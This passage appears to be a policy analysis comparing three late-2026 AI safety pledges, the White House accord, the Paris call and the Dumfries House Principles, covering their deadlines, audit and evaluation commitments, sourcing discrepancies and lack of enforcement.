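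On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set the first dates. CNA (2026) carried a Reuters summary of the White House statement, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes one passage more fully. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its quotation agrees with the shorter one from Reuters.

| Wording | What the companies will do | Date |
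|---|---|---|
| "Agreed to" | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| "Agreed to" | Announce a roadmap and timeline for internal technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| "Committed to" | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| "Will aim to" | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

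The companies committed to having minimum standards by 1 February, but only to trying to have their board committees meet by then. The weaker commitment is odd, because a meeting is by far the easiest item in the table to arrange. OpenAI already has a safety committee that can stop it from releasing a model. Perhaps some of the other companies still had to choose independent directors, which can be awkward when a founder controls the votes that elect the board.

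The controls themselves have no deadline yet. Each company needs only a plan for them by the end of December, so it could meet every date in the table before its monitoring works. The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which will at first leave the auditors little to audit against. This could be an advantage if the auditors help to write the standards, but they would then be auditing companies against rules they had partly written.

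The wording also changed between September and December. In the accord the companies promised to monitor "capabilities and alignment", but the December passage on the roadmap mentions only alignment. It names cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of critical areas and leaves out chemical threats. The White House may just have shortened the text, but a company whose roadmap omits tests of dangerous capabilities will be able to cite the December statement as justification. However, the companies are now to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is a broader job than checking whether the controls work as intended.

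The standards due in January are "internal", so each company can apparently write its own. Six sets of standards would make it hard to compare the companies' audits. The regular meetings might make the standards more alike, and may overlap with the standards body that three members of the Frontier Model Forum reportedly want to launch by early 2027.

For research, the roadmaps matter most. A company could list in its roadmap the kinds of misbehaviour that its monitoring can't yet detect and when it expects to detect them. That would give the accord something close to a dated research commitment without changing its text. Anthropic's own Roadmap shows that a company can publish goals of this kind and then drop them.

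The December deadline for an auditor will probably be easier for Anthropic and OpenAI to meet than for the other four, since both had announced embedded evaluators by mid-November. The timetable is still short for all six. The accord's first dates fall three and four months after the signing, whereas the Seoul signatories had almost nine months to write a safety framework.

The December meeting also showed why the list of risks can't stay fixed. The officials and the companies discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which someone will have to keep checking.

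### What "morally binding" means

The accord is not enforceable law, although Trump called it morally binding and, according to Business Standard, "almost like a constitution". It creates no new regulatory requirement, and no report of it mentions a penalty. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the December deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The legal risk comes mainly from older law. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating some signatories, could act against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor.

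The accord acknowledges that it may not be enough, and says that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The companies say they are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them. That commitment could help whoever drafts a bill, because the six companies will find it hard to call the four layers impractical after promising to adopt them. However, the accord does not commit anyone to supporting such a bill.

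Zuckerberg made the supporters' case in a post the next day, calling it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to strong controls and several layers of audits. He thought people could now have more confidence that the technology would work as intended. The commitment to outside audits does go beyond the 2023 pledge, under which outside experts tested models but nobody audited the companies' own controls. But Zuckerberg's conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A promise to install controls gives people some reason for confidence, and a published audit would give them a much better one. The reported text doesn't require a company to publish its auditor's findings.

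Another argument for the accord rests on the belief that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Huang had defended the same view that September, when he argued against a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). This is a sensible way to assign the daily work, because each company knows its own systems best. It is less convincing for research, because a company pays the whole cost of a better test but shares the benefit with its rivals.

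*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, is more reserved. It contrasts the accord with the executive order of June 2026, under which developers can let the government examine a model before its release. Amid rising concern about safety, the firm writes, the White House "apparently went in the other direction" and endorsed a light approach. A company can use both arrangements, but it chooses its own examiner under the accord, while the government examines the model under the June order.

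Some people outside the administration want more than the accord provides. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, asking for faster work on defensive AI tools and strong security standards for autonomous agents. In early December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published an open letter asking Congress for compulsory safety disclosures and a separate AI regulator. Either proposal would address the accord's main weakness, which is that the companies write the standards and decide what the public learns about them.

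The task force is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Counted from its creation on 4 October, that period ends on 1 February 2027, one day after the last date in the table. By then the task force will be able to say which companies have auditors and written standards, but it will hardly be able to judge whether the controls work.

### The Paris call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, some in Paris and others by video. They included heads of state or government from eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary, executives from seven AI companies, and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, according to ABC Color, citing a French presidency communiqué. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris call.

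Many of those present did not sign it. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list from the Canadian prime minister's office:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
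- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in the meeting but are not on the list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the governments that endorsed the call, probably by mistake. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Macron claimed commitments "from everyone on three priorities" in a post that NDTV (2026) translated, but some of those commitments must have been spoken. The declaration remains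 open to new signatories.

The Paris call's first priority, evaluation, comes close to a research commitment. Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for assessing and managing the risks of advanced models, drawing on the work of NAAIMES, an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The assessments will focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems. The signatories will also publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository.

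Writing such a framework takes more than collecting existing tests. Two laboratories can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because one allowed more time, provided better tools or tested a version that refuses less often. Before the results can be compared, the signatories have to agree on these conditions and check that different testers get similar results. This is research on measurement, and it will need repeating whenever models gain an ability that the framework doesn't cover.

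The repository would make the promise easy to check, since anyone could see which models it covered and how old the results were. But it could omit important results. The presidency's summary does not specify who decides which results are sensitive, and companies have the best reason to withhold the results that matter most, such as those on biological weapons. If the repository relied on signatories, it would also lack some of the most capable models, because Google, Meta and xAI have not signed. Outside researchers could still test the versions sold to the public.

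The second priority is to share warnings. The signatories will strengthen early alerts and reports of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and will consider a new international body or procedure for sharing them. Governments also plan confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Incident reports are valuable to researchers because they show failures that nobody thought to test for.

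The third concerns responsibility. Developers will publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and create ways to interrupt them. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The promise to make models interruptible raises a research problem. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* points out that the declaration doesn't settle how to stop a system that runs on many servers, or give any international authority the power to order a halt. The problem is worse for developers that publish their models' weights, since they can't switch off copies on other people's computers. A signatory that took this promise seriously would have to study which safeguards still work once it no longer controls a model.

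The declaration has no sanctions or compulsory deadlines. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work". The history of these pledges gives him considerable support, but "never" is too strong. Most signatories of the Seoul pledge published safety frameworks, although it had no penalties either. But those frameworks had a deadline, and the Paris repository so far has none.

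### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on relations between Britain, Europe and the United States, then ran confidential talks. On 4 December the foundation published ten principles, and the king held a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch them.

The principles are much broader than the other two pledges. They call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design", to work for the good of humanity and nature, and to spread its benefits and burdens fairly. Under the principles, people rather than machines should decide whether to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty. The principles also call for developers to address "potential existential risks" and for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, attacks on critical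 systems and AI that copies itself.

Reports differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as signatories. Freedom Bunker also cites the BBC but reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them without formally signing. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* also reports that they agreed, and the Associated Press report on WSOC-TV describes their representatives only as "on hand". IT-Online (2026), which reads like the foundation's own announcement, mentions no signatures. Freedom Bunker is a weak source on its own, but most of the evidence is consistent with its account, so it is safer to call the companies supporters than signatories.

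The guest list also suggests a looser commitment than the accord's. Anthropic sent its regional policy lead, Liam Booth-Smith, and OpenAI sent George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs its work with governments. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, was the best-known technologist there, but he had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Four chief executives signed the accord in person, along with Musk and OpenAI's president.

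According to IT-Online, the principles are meant to describe human values and limits against which people can judge their choices, "not to prescribe a regulatory system". They have no enforcement or reporting requirement, and no account of them mentions a specific duty to do research. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but thought engineers still had to put them into practice, for example by testing and monitoring systems as they evolve.

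One principle could nevertheless affect research. Developers and the companies that deploy their models "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". If "foreseeable" covered only harms a company had actually foreseen, the company could reduce its responsibility by not looking for dangers, and its safety researchers' findings could add to that responsibility. If the word covers whatever a careful developer would have foreseen, failing to look is no defense, and research helps a company avoid blame. Courts usually apply the second standard in negligence cases. Any government that turns this principle into law should adopt that standard explicitly.

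### The three pledges compared

| | White House accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company support | Six signed | Ten signed | Several helped draft and agreed; probably none signed |
| Research owed | None named; monitoring and audits require repeated tests | A common framework for evaluating and managing risks | None specified |
| Checking | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Independent experts and a public repository | None |
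| Deadline | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | None |
| Consequence of a breach | No penalty; "morally binding" | No sanctions | No enforcement |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris call. They could connect the two by having their auditors' findings published in the Paris repository, in its standard format and with sensitive parts removed. Outsiders could then read evidence produced under the accord, and the repository would receive material on a schedule. Neither pledge requires this or appears to forbid it.

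Google and Nvidia support the accord and the Dumfries principles but not the Paris call, which involves more publication than either. Microsoft, though American, signed in Paris but not in Washington. Companies may make these choices for reasons unrelated to safety, such as good relations with a particular government. Still, a developer that accepts private audits but declines a shared public repository has chosen the pledge that gives outsiders less information.

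The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go further in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies. He wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester that November. The G20 includes both the United States and China, neither of which signed in Paris, so its members may find a shared method of testing easier to accept than shared limits on what companies build.
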